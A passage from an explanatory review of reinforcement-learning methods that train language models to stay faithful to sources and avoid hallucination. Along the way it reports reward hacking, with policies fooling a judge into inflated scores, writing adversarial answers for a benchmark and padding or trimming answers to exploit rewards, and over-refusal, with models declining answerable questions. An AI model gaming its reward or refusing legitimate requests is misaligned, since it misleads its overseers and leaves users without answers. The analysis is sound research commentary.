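Judged by RAGTruth's labels, the large general models catch nearly all the unsupported answers but flag too many others. DeepSeek flagged 2.2 answers for every one the annotators had marked, while HA-GRM flagged 0.83. The false alarms in *LEMON* were mostly in list-like answers and descriptions.

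But RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors, so some of these flags are probably right. The RT4CHART team (a different Yu and colleagues) also ran their procedure with a larger model, GLM-4.7. On the 408 answers with fuller labels, it caught 98.3% of the flawed ones, and 80.8% of its flags were correct. LettuceDetect, a small detector trained on RAGTruth's original labels, caught only 23.3% of the flawed answers. On the team's own, larger set of relabelled answers, only 66.3% of GLM-4.7's flags were correct, so the procedure does over-flag somewhat. HA-GRM was also trained on RAGTruth's original labels and may have learned to overlook the same errors as LettuceDetect.

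Even by the original labels, HA-GRM caught only 60.8% of the flawed summaries. If this rate held during training, about four in ten flawed summaries would receive the full faithfulness reward and be eligible for the writing reward too. Its writing judgments are also unreliable, since they matched human preferences in only 59.9% of pairs on a separate test.

### What HARPO's policies learned

The training prompts were 2,217 summarization tasks, 1,452 questions and 3,000 creative-writing requests. Creative writing made up 95% of the prompts at the start of training, about 69% halfway through and 5% at the end. Yu and colleagues tested the policies on 831 articles from Vectara's original leaderboard, 2,556 questions from MultiHopRAG, and the creative-writing and general parts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

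| Training | Summaries flagged | MultiHopRAG answers flagged | Creative writing | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

HARPO reduced the number of flagged MultiHopRAG answers from 84 to 26 and improved both writing scores. Training on faithfulness alone left about as few errors, but creative writing and general performance fell by about half. The summaries from the faithfulness-only policy also became shorter, which may partly explain why they had few errors.

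HARPO's summaries got longer, peaked after about 60 training steps and then levelled off. Shorter summaries are therefore unlikely to explain most of its gain, although the paper shows lengths only in a graph. The paper doesn't report refusals or copying, and no humans checked the policies' answers.

In principle, withholding the writing reward from flawed answers should work better than averaging the two rewards. With averaging, a beautifully written answer with a tenth of its text flagged earns 0.45, almost as much as a dull but faithful one, which earns 0.5. Under HARPO's rule, the flawed answer earns −0.1 and the faithful one earns 1.

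But the order of the training data seems to matter more. When Yu and colleagues kept the rule but mixed the prompts evenly throughout training, HA-GRM flagged 4.09% of the summaries. When they put creative writing last, it flagged 9.64%, more than before training. The policy probably carried over patterns from creative writing, such as adding detail, into its summaries. Yu and colleagues don't say whether the averaging baseline used HARPO's schedule. If the baseline mixed the prompts evenly, its 3.73% should be compared with 4.09%, and withholding the writing reward did not lower the share of summaries flagged.

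Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences, such as 26 flagged answers against 23, could be due to chance. The improvement over the untrained model is more reliable, because it appeared in all five models they trained. For Qwen3-8B, for example, the share of flagged summaries fell from 4.93% to 1.56%.

### RLFH: a reward for each statement

An earlier method places rewards inside the answer. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, introduced RLFH, which trains models to answer factual questions from memory. It measures factuality rather than faithfulness, but it could use supplied documents in the same way:

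1. The policy writes an answer, then splits it into sentences and the sentences into statements.
2. The policy compares each statement with Wikipedia passages and labels it correct, wrong or unverifiable, with separate labels for hedged statements. It also rates how informative the statement is, from 1 to 5.
3. A program matches each statement to the words it came from and puts a reward on its last token. Another reward, for informativeness, goes to each sentence.
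4. PPO updates the policy.

The informativeness reward is meant to prevent refusals and very short answers. With the settings for Qwen2.5-7B, a statement rated 3 adds 0.34 to the reward if it is correct and subtracts 1.28 if it is wrong. Without the informativeness reward, including the statement would increase the expected reward only if it were more than 79% likely to be correct. But a sentence with one such statement also gets 0.67 for informativeness, even if the statement is wrong, which lowers the threshold to about 37%. A second statement in the same sentence adds only 0.43 for informativeness, so its threshold is 53%. The policy therefore gains from including one doubtful fact in a sentence, but gains less from adding more.

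Refusals increased anyway. In a test that asks for biographies, the share of correct statements in Qwen's answers rose from 46.7% to 52.3%, while the share of requests it answered fell from 73.1% to 59.3%. Wen and colleagues also tried putting the same rewards at the end of each sentence or adding them up for the whole answer:

| Where the reward goes | Correct statements, biographies | Requests answered |
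|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 73.1% |
| End of the answer | 49.3% | 65.4% |
| End of each sentence | 50.6% | 63.7% |
| End of each statement | 52.3% | 59.3% |

More precise rewards made Qwen's answers more accurate but also led it to answer fewer requests, so some of the improvement may come from declining to write about obscure people. Declining could be sensible for a model that answers from memory if it would otherwise have got those biographies wrong, but nobody checked whether it would have. With Llama-3.1-8B, rewarding each statement also gave the most accurate biographies and the most refusals, but rewarding each sentence increased the share of requests the model answered.

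### How BALTO balances credit

BALTO, from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tencent, penalizes only the faulty words and gives matching credit to supported ones:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt that includes documents.
2. A separate verifier, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, extracts the claims from each answer, checks them against the documents and quotes the smallest part of each bad claim that is wrong. If a claim says revenue "declined by 11.4% in 2024" and only the figure is wrong, the verifier quotes "11.4%".
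3. Each faulty token gets an advantage of −1.
4. Each token in a supported claim gets N⁻/N⁺, where N⁻ is the number of faulty tokens in the answer and N⁺ is the number in supported claims.
5. All other tokens get 0, including the correct part of a bad claim.

Suppose the reply is "The footbridge closed in March after inspectors found corrosion in two of its cables. The repairs will take about six weeks." If we count words as tokens, "six" gets −1, each of the 14 words in the first sentence gets 1/14, or about 0.07, and the rest of the second sentence gets 0. The update makes "six" less likely at that point without directly making the policy less likely to give a repair time. It doesn't indicate that the right word is "ten", which the policy has to get from the notice.

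BALTO's credits and penalties add up to zero, which is meant to prevent two biases. If BALTO only penalized faulty tokens, the policy would learn to make fewer claims, and its answers would become shorter. If every supported token instead earned a fixed credit of 1, an answer with 100 supported tokens and three faulty ones would receive 100 points of credit and three of penalty, and the policy would learn to pad its answers with safe facts. Under BALTO's rule, each of the 100 supported tokens gets a credit of 0.03.

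An answer with no errors gets 0 everywhere, so it has no effect on training. This removes GRPO's direct reward for refusing, but it also means that nothing directly encourages the policy to be thorough.

Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that BALTO makes training more stable. GRPO's penalty for a flawed answer is √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that are faithful, so it grows without limit as p approaches 1. In practice the penalty stays modest, because in a group of eight answers with at least one flawed, p is at most 7/8 and the penalty is at most about 2.6.

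Their other result is that BALTO's updates vary less than GRPO's if four times the average of (N⁻)² is smaller than the answer's length in tokens. If 2.77% of the tokens in every answer are faulty, this condition holds for answers of up to about 325 tokens. Updates might still vary less in longer answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### BALTO against other rewards

Li and colleagues compared BALTO with two GRPO rewards that score whole answers. One gives a point only if every claim is supported, and the other is the share of supported claims. They also tested FSPO, from *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), which adjusts the advantage within an answer so that it is always positive for supported claims and negative for unsupported ones. The size of the advantage still depends on how the whole answer compares with the others in its group.

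The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth and on the financial questions, including two variants of BALTO. "Faithful" is the percentage of answers in which the verifier found no unsupported claim. "As many claims" is the percentage of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same prompt.

| Training | RAGTruth: faithful | RAGTruth: as many claims | Finance: faithful | Finance: as many claims |
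|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | – | 34.6 | – |
| GRPO, all or nothing | 89.8 | 55.6 | 90.2 | 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of claims | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| FSPO | 73.1 | 84.9 | 59.4 | 82.0 |
| BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| BALTO, penalties only | 86.0 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| BALTO, fixed credit of 1 | 72.2 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 77.4 |

The two variants show the predicted biases. Using only penalties led to answers with fewer claims, while adding a fixed credit led to answers that had more claims but were faithful much less often. FSPO's results resemble the fixed-credit variant's, probably because FSPO also credits every supported claim without limiting the total.

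BALTO's advantage over the simple share-of-claims reward is smaller. On RAGTruth, BALTO was faithful more often but matched the untrained model's number of claims slightly less often. On the financial questions, its faithfulness was less than a point higher, but it kept more claims.

The claims measure is easy to misread because a policy that wrote as many claims as the untrained model on average, with random variation, would score only a little over 50, not 100. BALTO's 57.9 on the financial questions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its answers contained less information, though the 39.1 for all-or-nothing GRPO probably does. Li and colleagues multiply this measure by faithfulness to get an overall score, and set the untrained model's claims measure to 100. By that score, BALTO made Qwen3-4B worse on RAGTruth (53.3 against 62.2) and on finance (37.3 against 57.1), but much of this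 drop comes from the choice of baseline. Still, only 42.1% of BALTO's financial answers with Qwen3-4B had as many claims as the untrained model's, so that policy probably did say less.

The number of claims also doesn't measure whether an answer contains the important ones. A test on MT-RAG, a set of conversations about retrieved documents, gives better evidence because it compares answers with reference answers. BALTO raised the share of the reference's words that appeared in the answers from 44.7% to 47.4%, while the share-of-claims reward left it almost unchanged at 44.4%. BALTO's answers also contained fewer words that weren't in the reference. This suggests that the policy didn't become more faithful just by leaving things out, though word overlap is a crude measure.

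Marking the smallest faulty part also mattered. When Li and colleagues penalized whole claims, the share of faithful financial answers fell from 92.5% to 82.4%, and the claims measure fell from 57.9% to 46.8%. To test the effect of labelling mistakes, they left 20% of the faulty tokens unmarked, which lowered faithfulness to 87.5%. Marking 20% of the supported tokens as faulty lowered it to 76.5%. They conclude that false alarms do more damage than missed errors, but the second test introduced many more mistakes because answers have far more supported tokens than faulty ones.

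### Judging a policy by its own reward model

HARPO's hallucination rates come from HA-GRM, which also supplied the rewards, a limitation Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They took their test articles from Vectara's leaderboard but didn't report results from Vectara's own classifier, which would have been a more independent check.

If HA-GRM catches 61% of flawed summaries, as it did on RAGTruth, and raises no false alarms, the true hallucination rate is roughly 12% for the untrained Qwen3-4B and 2% for HARPO. If training had brought no improvement and HARPO's true rate were still 12%, HA-GRM would have to be catching only about 9% of HARPO's flawed summaries.

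A drop that large is possible. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a policy against a judge on questions with known answers. True accuracy stayed at about 20%, while the judge's score ended up 74 points higher. Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers, and 55% of the wrong answers passed even when three judges had to agree. The judge rejected almost all of these answers when it first had to work out its own. The gap between the judge's score and true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so the score can be inflated less when most answers are right. That limits how misleading HARPO's rates can be, but its six-point improvement on summaries is well within that limit.

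HARPO's writing scores have a similar problem. HA-GRM learned its writing preferences from Arena-Hard-v2.0, the benchmark that Yu and colleagues used to test creative writing, and they don't say whether the prompts overlap. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained with some judges learned to write adversarial answers that score well on Arena-Hard.

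BALTO's verifier also supplied both the rewards and the faithfulness scores, but the paper offers more evidence from outside the verifier. People checked the verifier's judgments on 90 answers and found that it caught 92.4% of the unsupported claims and that 81.3% of its flags were correct. The paper doesn't say whether trained policies wrote those answers. A different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, usually chose BALTO's answers over those of the other trained policies, although with Qwen3-4B it chose the share-of-claims policy's financial answers over BALTO's.

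The results are less reassuring on ConFiQA, whose passages contradict well-known facts. A program checks whether each answer gives the passage's version of a fact or the original one, and a score of 50 means the two are equally common. With Qwen3-8B, BALTO raised this score from 70.6 to 80.2. With Qwen3-4B, the verifier's faithfulness score rose from 80.3% to 99.0%, but the program's score rose only from 36.8 to 38.6, so the original fact still appeared more often than the passage's version, by 23 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with 99% faithfulness. The program may be miscounting answers that mention the original fact for some other reason, but the verifier may also be passing answers that ignore the passage.

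Results for factuality methods may change a lot when their developers don't choose the tests. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five published methods on the same model and scored them all with the same tools. None substantially improved on the untrained model. One method had the highest precision on biographies, but only because the model trained with it wrote roughly one sentence per person, with an average of 0.4 supported claims.

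One of the five methods was Chen and colleagues' reward, described earlier, which combines correctness, detail and a judge's preference. The policy trained on it made at least one claim that was true but irrelevant to the request in 36% of its biographies. Amatya and colleagues may have underestimated the methods, because they trained each one only once and with less training than the original papers used. For Chen and colleagues' reward, they used only a tenth as many updates.

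They also scored every method's answers with every method's reward. The rewards disagreed with one another and with the benchmarks, and only two of the five scored the answers of the policy trained on them highest. HARPO and BALTO could be tested the same way, with each one's verifier scoring the other's policies.

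## MedAgent-R1 and GRACE: rewarding faithful reasoning steps

HARPO and BALTO check the wording of the final answer, but many models now reason at length before answering, and they can reach a correct answer through steps that the source doesn't support. Suppose that, according to a notice, repairs to the Harbour Street footbridge start in May and take ten weeks. A cyclist asks whether the bridge will be open on 1 June, and a model reasons that the repairs start in May and take six weeks, so the bridge will still be closed. The answer is correct because the repairs would run past 1 June in either case, but the six-week step contradicts the notice. A reward for correct answers would reinforce that step along with the rest.

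Pham and colleagues call a step *context-faithful* if the source states it or logically implies it. They use *process faithfulness* for the separate question of whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The model might have relied on the six-week figure, or it might have settled on "no" before it wrote anything and then described the notice accurately. The rewards in this section concern only support in the source.

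Such mismatches are common in GRACE, their benchmark of reasoning steps. Of the test replies with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The test set was deliberately weighted towards cases that are hard to judge, so the figure for ordinary replies may differ. One question is about the main airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The model adds that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which is true but not in the passages, and correctly answers Stockholm Arlanda.

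### MedAgent-R1's task and reward

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model to answer medical exam questions by searching clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and research abstracts. The model alternates between reasoning and searching, then summarizes the evidence and gives its answer. Each sentence of the summary must cite a numbered search result. The reward checks the summary but not the reasoning before it, so it encourages a faithful justification rather than faithful reasoning steps in the strict sense.

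The reward, published in August 2026, has four terms:

- *Correct answer* (weight 1): the policy earns 1 point, but only if the support score below is positive.
- *Support* (weight 0.5): an entailment classifier estimates how likely it is that a cited search result entails each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support score is their average. If any claim scores lower or has no citation, the support score is −0.5.
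- *Relevant searches* (weight 0.2): this is the share of searches that return relevant text.
- *Number of searches* (weight 0.1): the penalty grows with each search and reaches −1 at eight. It discourages the policy from collecting results until one happens to support each claim.

If the policy makes three relevant searches and its claims average 0.9 for support, a correct answer earns a reward of 1.61 and a wrong one earns 0.61. A correct answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.09, which is less than a wrong answer earns when all the claims in its summary are supported.

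The reward gives no direct incentive to write a complete summary and no incentive to abstain. A reply that cites its evidence accurately but gives no answer scores no higher than a wrong answer, while a guess might get the extra point.

### Better answers with worse support

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 38,000 examples with correct answers and well-supported summaries. They then trained it further with GRPO, using either the full reward or a reward for correct answers alone. To test the summaries, they had three physicians list the claims a good summary should contain for each of 800 questions.

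| Training | Correct answers | Claims without support or citation | Overlap with physicians' claims (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Answer reward only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by 5 points but nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. In one example, about a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack, the answer-only policy ran one search, recommended the right drugs and wrote that one of them cut major cardiovascular events by 38%. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The policy had taken the 38% from memory and applied it to the wrong outcome. The policy trained with the full reward found the trial report and cited the 38% correctly.

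A composite metric would have hidden this decline. GPT-5.5 rated each reply from 0 to 5 on five qualities, and their average is the composite score:

| Training | Correctness | Relevance | Consistency | Factual support | Avoiding overclaiming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.78 | 3.55 | 3.42 | 3.25 | 3.10 | 3.42 |
| Answer reward only | 4.38 | 3.85 | 4.20 | 2.82 | 3.00 | 3.65 |
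| Full reward | 4.35 | 4.18 | 4.42 | 4.55 | 4.40 | 4.38 |

With the answer-only reward, three ratings rose by a total of 1.68 points and two fell by a total of 0.53, so the average of all five rose by 0.23. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that training had made the model more reliable. The full reward raised both correctness and factual support above their starting levels.

The rise to 31.8% may partly reflect missing citations, because the metric counts any claim without a citation as fabricated, even if a search result supports it. The share of claims with a citation ranged from 72% to 98% across the models in the study. If the answer-only policy had the 72% rate, missing citations would account for 28 of its 31.8 percentage points. But its summaries also overlapped less with the physicians' claims, so missing citations were probably not the only problem.

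The full-reward policy's F1 of 82.6 is possible only if its summaries covered at least 70% of the physicians' claims on average, so it didn't succeed by writing almost nothing. Copying increased slightly, with a measure of word overlap with the evidence rising from 0.31 after fine-tuning to 0.34 with the full reward.

The faithfulness judge, GPT-5.5, was independent of the classifier that supplied the reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar rates of unsupported claims, 32.5% for the answer-only policy and 5.2% for the other. Two physicians also checked 300 claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. They found 29.9% of the answer-only policy's claims unsupported and 5.2% of the other policy's. These rates are surprisingly close to GPT-5.5's for the whole test. Chen and colleagues had deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged, which should have raised both rates.

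They didn't count refusals, which makes another of their experiments harder to interpret. When they replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions, the answer-only policy's accuracy fell by 5 points, to 69.4%, while the full-reward policy's fell by 17 points, to 58.5%. The full-reward policy evidently depends more on the search results. It may have answered wrongly because it relied on irrelevant text, or it may have reported that the evidence was insufficient, as its prompt requires. Reporting this would be a justified abstention, but the accuracy score counts both responses as errors.

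### GRACE's step labels

GRACE has labels for each step of the reasoning itself. Pham and colleagues collected ten models' replies to questions from four datasets. Two of the datasets require the model to connect facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the other two come from logic exams. The researchers kept only the exam questions that can be answered from the passage alone.

Each step is labeled faithful or unfaithful, and each unfaithful step also has an explanation and one of eight error types. For the Wikipedia questions, the types are unsupported claims, contradictions, confused entities, and overlooked evidence. For the exams, they are reversing the logic, misreading the argument, breaking a stated rule, and overreaching. An example of overreaching is concluding that every advance in genetics raises ethical dilemmas when the passage says that "almost all" do.

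Three language models labelled the training data, and the researchers kept 6,915 replies, mainly those on which the models agreed. People labelled the 437 test replies, which come from cases where the models disagreed.

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to label each step so that the labels could be used as a reward. The model reached an F1 of 68.6 for faithfulness on the human-labelled test, compared with 77.5 for the much larger Gemma-4-31B. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives up to 1 point for matching the known answer and up to 1 for the share of its steps that the reward model accepts, and it loses a point for bad formatting.

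As in HARPO, the reward model finds the faulty parts, but the whole reply gets a single score. A policy could also raise that score by adding steps that just restate the source, and the paper doesn't report how many steps the trained policies wrote.

### The comparison at three sizes

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with and without the step reward. The two middle columns give the average overlap with the correct answer (F1), and the last two give the average faithfulness of the steps according to two judges.

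| Model and reward | Logic exams | Wikipedia questions | Faithfulness, Qwen judge | Faithfulness, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, untrained | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| Answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4 billion, untrained | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| Answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| Answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
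| 8 billion, untrained | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

When trained with the answer reward alone, the smallest model improved greatly on the Wikipedia questions, but its steps became less faithful. The largest model's faithfulness also fell, by 2.2 points under one judge and 0.9 under the other, while the middle model's rose slightly. So answer-only training doesn't always reduce faithfulness, and model size alone doesn't predict when it will.

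Adding the step reward raised every score at every model size. The smallest model gained 6 to 7 points in faithfulness over its untrained version, but the others gained less than 2, which is small enough that repeated runs would be useful.

The judges were not independent of the reward, because both belong to model families that labelled the reward model's training data, and the Qwen judge was itself one of the labellers. This makes the gains from the step reward less trustworthy than the falls under answer-only training, where the policies never trained on those labels. The study has no refusal count, but refusals probably don't explain the gains, because a refusal would score close to zero for overlap with the answer, and overlap also improved.

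### Credit for individual steps

Two studies from February 2026 direct the reward to particular steps. Confusingly, both call their method FaithRL.

*Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole reply. A verifier then checks each step against a list of the facts needed to answer the question. A positive advantage is applied only to the faithful steps, and a negative one only to the unfaithful steps. In the cyclist's reply, training would make the step about May more likely and leave the six-week step alone.

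In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) train small reasoning models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. If the answer is wrong, every part of the reply gets −1. If the answer is right, Vectara's HHEM classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning, which gets 1 if it passes and −1 if it fails. Further penalties discourage repeating earlier sentences, since harmless repetition would otherwise earn the full reward.

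They also use the classifier to produce better examples. When the classifier flags a sentence, the policy keeps the text before it and writes a new continuation. In the cyclist example, training could then compare two replies that both begin with the repairs starting in May, but one then gives six weeks and the other ten.

| Method | Unsupported step in a reply with the right answer | Supported step in a reply with the wrong answer |
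|---|---|---|
| MedAgent-R1 (claims in the summary) | The whole reply loses its point for correctness | The reply earns credit if every claim has support |
| GRACE | The whole reply earns slightly less | The whole reply earns slightly more |
| Gui's FaithRL | Usually no credit for that step | Usually no penalty for that step |
| Nie's FaithRL | −1 for that sentence | −1 for that sentence |

Nie's rule is harsher than Gui's both on sound reasoning that leads to a wrong answer and on bad steps that don't make the answer wrong.

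### Fewer errors or more refusals?

Gui and colleagues trained on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts, including some that the supplied documents can't answer. Their training raised the share of faithful steps in Qwen2.5-7B's replies from 51.4% to 82.5%. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the answer, left that share roughly unchanged.

This measure of faithfulness is unusually strict. A step must draw on the facts needed for the answer, so an accurate sentence about an irrelevant document counts as unfaithful. Some of the rise could come from the policy leaving out such sentences. The same model, Llama-3.3-70B, was also the verifier during training and the judge afterwards, so the policy may have learned to write steps that this particular model accepts.

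The study does count refusals. Its reward for whole answers favours refusing over answering wrongly, a kind of reward that the next section covers, and a justified abstention counts as correct. Averaged over three datasets, GRPO and FaithRL were correct almost equally often with Qwen2.5-7B (82.8% and 82.4%), but FaithRL gave wrong answers half as often (7.3% against 14.4%). The results on answerable questions alone are less favourable:

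| Answerable questions | GRPO: right | GRPO: wrong | GRPO: refused | FaithRL: right | FaithRL: wrong | FaithRL: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 82.0% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 78.0% | 8.6% | 13.4% |
| HotpotQA | 86.8% | 11.1% | 2.1% | 79.8% | 8.3% | 11.9% |
| MuSiQue | 65.9% | 23.5% | 10.6% | 54.2% | 9.1% | 36.7% |

On MuSiQue, FaithRL reduced wrong answers by 14 points and right answers by 12, and refused more than a third of the questions it could have answered. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern with smaller differences. FaithRL made up for these losses on unanswerable questions, where refusing is correct.

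In an ablation, Qwen2.5-7B trained with only the whole-answer reward got 50.7% of the answerable MuSiQue questions right and 12.2% wrong. Adding the step credit improved both figures, to 54.2% and 9.1%, with almost no change in refusals. On HotpotQA, however, it made both figures slightly worse. When Gui and colleagues added the step credit to ordinary GRPO, refusals on answerable MuSiQue questions rose from 10.6% to 38.1%. This may be because a reply that reasons accurately and then gives up has few steps to penalize.

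Nie and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a model's answers can be faithful far more often than its reasoning. On questions about news articles, 67.4% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 were faithful, but only 6% of its replies had reasoning that was faithful in every sentence. Many of the reasoning sentences had little effect on the answer. When the researchers considered only the sentences that most influenced the answer, all of them were faithful in 39% of replies.

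They also report that answer-only GRPO made this model's answers more faithful but its reasoning less faithful, although they show this only as a curve. The curve tracks replies with no unfaithful sentences, so it would fall if the reasoning only grew longer. The averages over five datasets are easier to interpret. With answer-only training, the share of faithful answers fell from 90.1% to 81.8% for Qwen3-1.7B but rose from 66.2% to 77.3% for the DeepSeek model.

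With Nie's method, these shares reached 91.5% and 79.8%, and the answers also overlapped more with the correct ones. In the DeepSeek model's replies with correct answers, the share of unfaithful sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. It fell even more, from 19.3% to 5.0%, among the sentences that most influenced the answer, so padding the reasoning with harmless remarks can't explain the improvement.

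Most of the gain in faithful answers came from the rewritten continuations. Without them, the DeepSeek model's share of faithful answers was 67.2%, barely above its starting point, even though each sentence still received its own reward.

Nie and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to judge faithfulness, but not to compute the reward. It could label an answer "not attempted", but they don't report how often it did. As with GRACE, a large rise in refusals is unlikely, because it would have lowered the overlap with the correct answers.

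## Binary retrieval-augmented reward and TruthRL: what happens to refusals

Most of the training studies described so far didn't count refusals, so some of the fall in unsupported statements could have come from models declining to answer. The studies in this section counted them in at least some tests. A full account needs three figures: the hallucination rate, the rate of wrongful refusals (where the model could have answered) and the rate of justified abstentions. Vectara's answer rate covers only wrongful refusals, because nearly every article on its leaderboard can be summarized.

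### When answering pays

Suppose a supported answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an unsupported answer earns −k. An answer with probability p of being supported earns p − k(1 − p) on average, so answering earns more than abstaining only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% if k is 1 and 80% if k is 4. If a model's answer about the Harbour Street footbridge has a 70% chance of being supported, it earns 0.4 on average if k is 1 and −0.5 if k is 4.

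If an abstention earns a different reward, a, the threshold becomes (a + k)/(1 + k). When an abstention earns the same reward as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the policy should always guess. When it earns the same reward as a fully supported answer, the threshold is 100%, so answering never has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Then only the drift penalty or other rewards, such as the completeness rewards from 2023, can keep the model answering. FACTS Grounding's first test also scores an abstention as highly as a fully supported answer, which is why the benchmark needs its eligibility test.

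With an all-or-nothing reward, p is the probability that every claim in the answer passes. If k is 4 and an answer has twenty independent claims, each claim needs a 98.9% chance of support before the answer is worth giving. But the policy can also leave out the claims it is least sure of instead of refusing. A reward that leads to refusals on questions with short answers may therefore lead to shorter answers when a question calls for a long one.

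### Binary retrieval-augmented reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters to answer from memory. Their reward concerns factuality rather than faithfulness to a supplied document. It works like this:

1. Before training, the researchers collect real user requests that call for facts. They run a web search for each one, using the reply in the original dataset as the query, and save up to ten pages.
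2. The policy answers the request without seeing the pages.
3. A search program picks the eight passages from those pages that best match the answer.
4. Qwen3-32B reads the whole answer and the passages. The answer gets 0 if anything in it contradicts them, and 1 otherwise.

If the saved pages include the council's notice, an answer that gives six weeks for the repairs gets 0. But an answer that adds a mention of galvanised steel can get 1 because the notice doesn't contradict it, so the reward is unsuitable for grounded generation without changes. The researchers also instruct the verifier not to count omissions as errors. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward of 1 as a perfect answer.

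Chen and colleagues chose an all-or-nothing score because they expected the policy to exploit partial credit. For comparison, they trained another policy on VeriScore, the share of an answer's claims that the pages support. A policy can raise that share by adding true but irrelevant facts or by replacing details with vague statements. Training on VeriScore lowered the eight-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers for overall quality, from 54.7 to 42.2, while the binary reward lowered it only to 53.9. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by a different Chen and colleagues, also builds on VeriScore.

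The two rewards also differ in that VeriScore checks claims one at a time and requires support for each. The researchers therefore tried a version that counted only contradicted claims as errors, and it also lowered the AlpacaEval score. Another variant, which gave full credit to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5, did badly as well. But it is a weak test of all-or-nothing scoring, because an answer with four false claims in ten would still earn the full reward. The BALTO experiments, which used supplied documents, showed the opposite pattern: the all-or-nothing reward preserved fewer claims than the share-of-claims reward. In those experiments an answer also lost the whole point for an unsupported addition, which gives the policy a stronger incentive to cut details.

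On long answers, the binary reward reduced false claims without much loss of correct ones. When the eight-billion-parameter model wrote biographies, the share of claims that GPT-4.1-mini didn't rate as supported fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. This test is stricter than the reward because it counts unsupported additions as errors. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

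These averages don't show whether the policy shortened every biography or declined to write some of them. Chen and colleagues report that some responses acknowledged a lack of knowledge about the person, but they don't report how many. Declining to write about obscure people would remove few correct claims, so it could produce similar averages.

They do count abstentions on short questions from PopQA, which asks about subjects of varying fame, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They prompted the model to reply "I don't know" when unsure. The table gives percentages of questions for the eight-billion-parameter model, some of them calculated from the published rates.

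| Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

On PopQA, abstentions rose by 47 points while right answers fell by 2.4, so about one in twenty of the extra abstentions replaced a right answer. On GPQA the figure was about one in six, though some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses. These are net figures, so they don't show any wrong answers that became right. The model also retained its knowledge, since its accuracy when the prompt required an answer was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, slightly higher than before training.

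The policy kept answering even though abstaining always earns the full reward. Chen and colleagues credit the drift penalty, but the weight they used for this model was only 0.001. At that weight, by the calculation in the first section, a rise in refusals from 5% to 50% would incur a penalty of less than 0.001.

The way GRPO computes advantages is a better explanation. If the policy reliably gets a question right, every reply in the group earns 1, all the advantages are zero, and training doesn't encourage abstention. If six of eight replies are wrong, one is right and one abstains, the correct reply and the abstention get the same positive advantage. Training therefore encourages abstention mainly on questions the policy often gets wrong, although the policy could start to abstain on other questions too.

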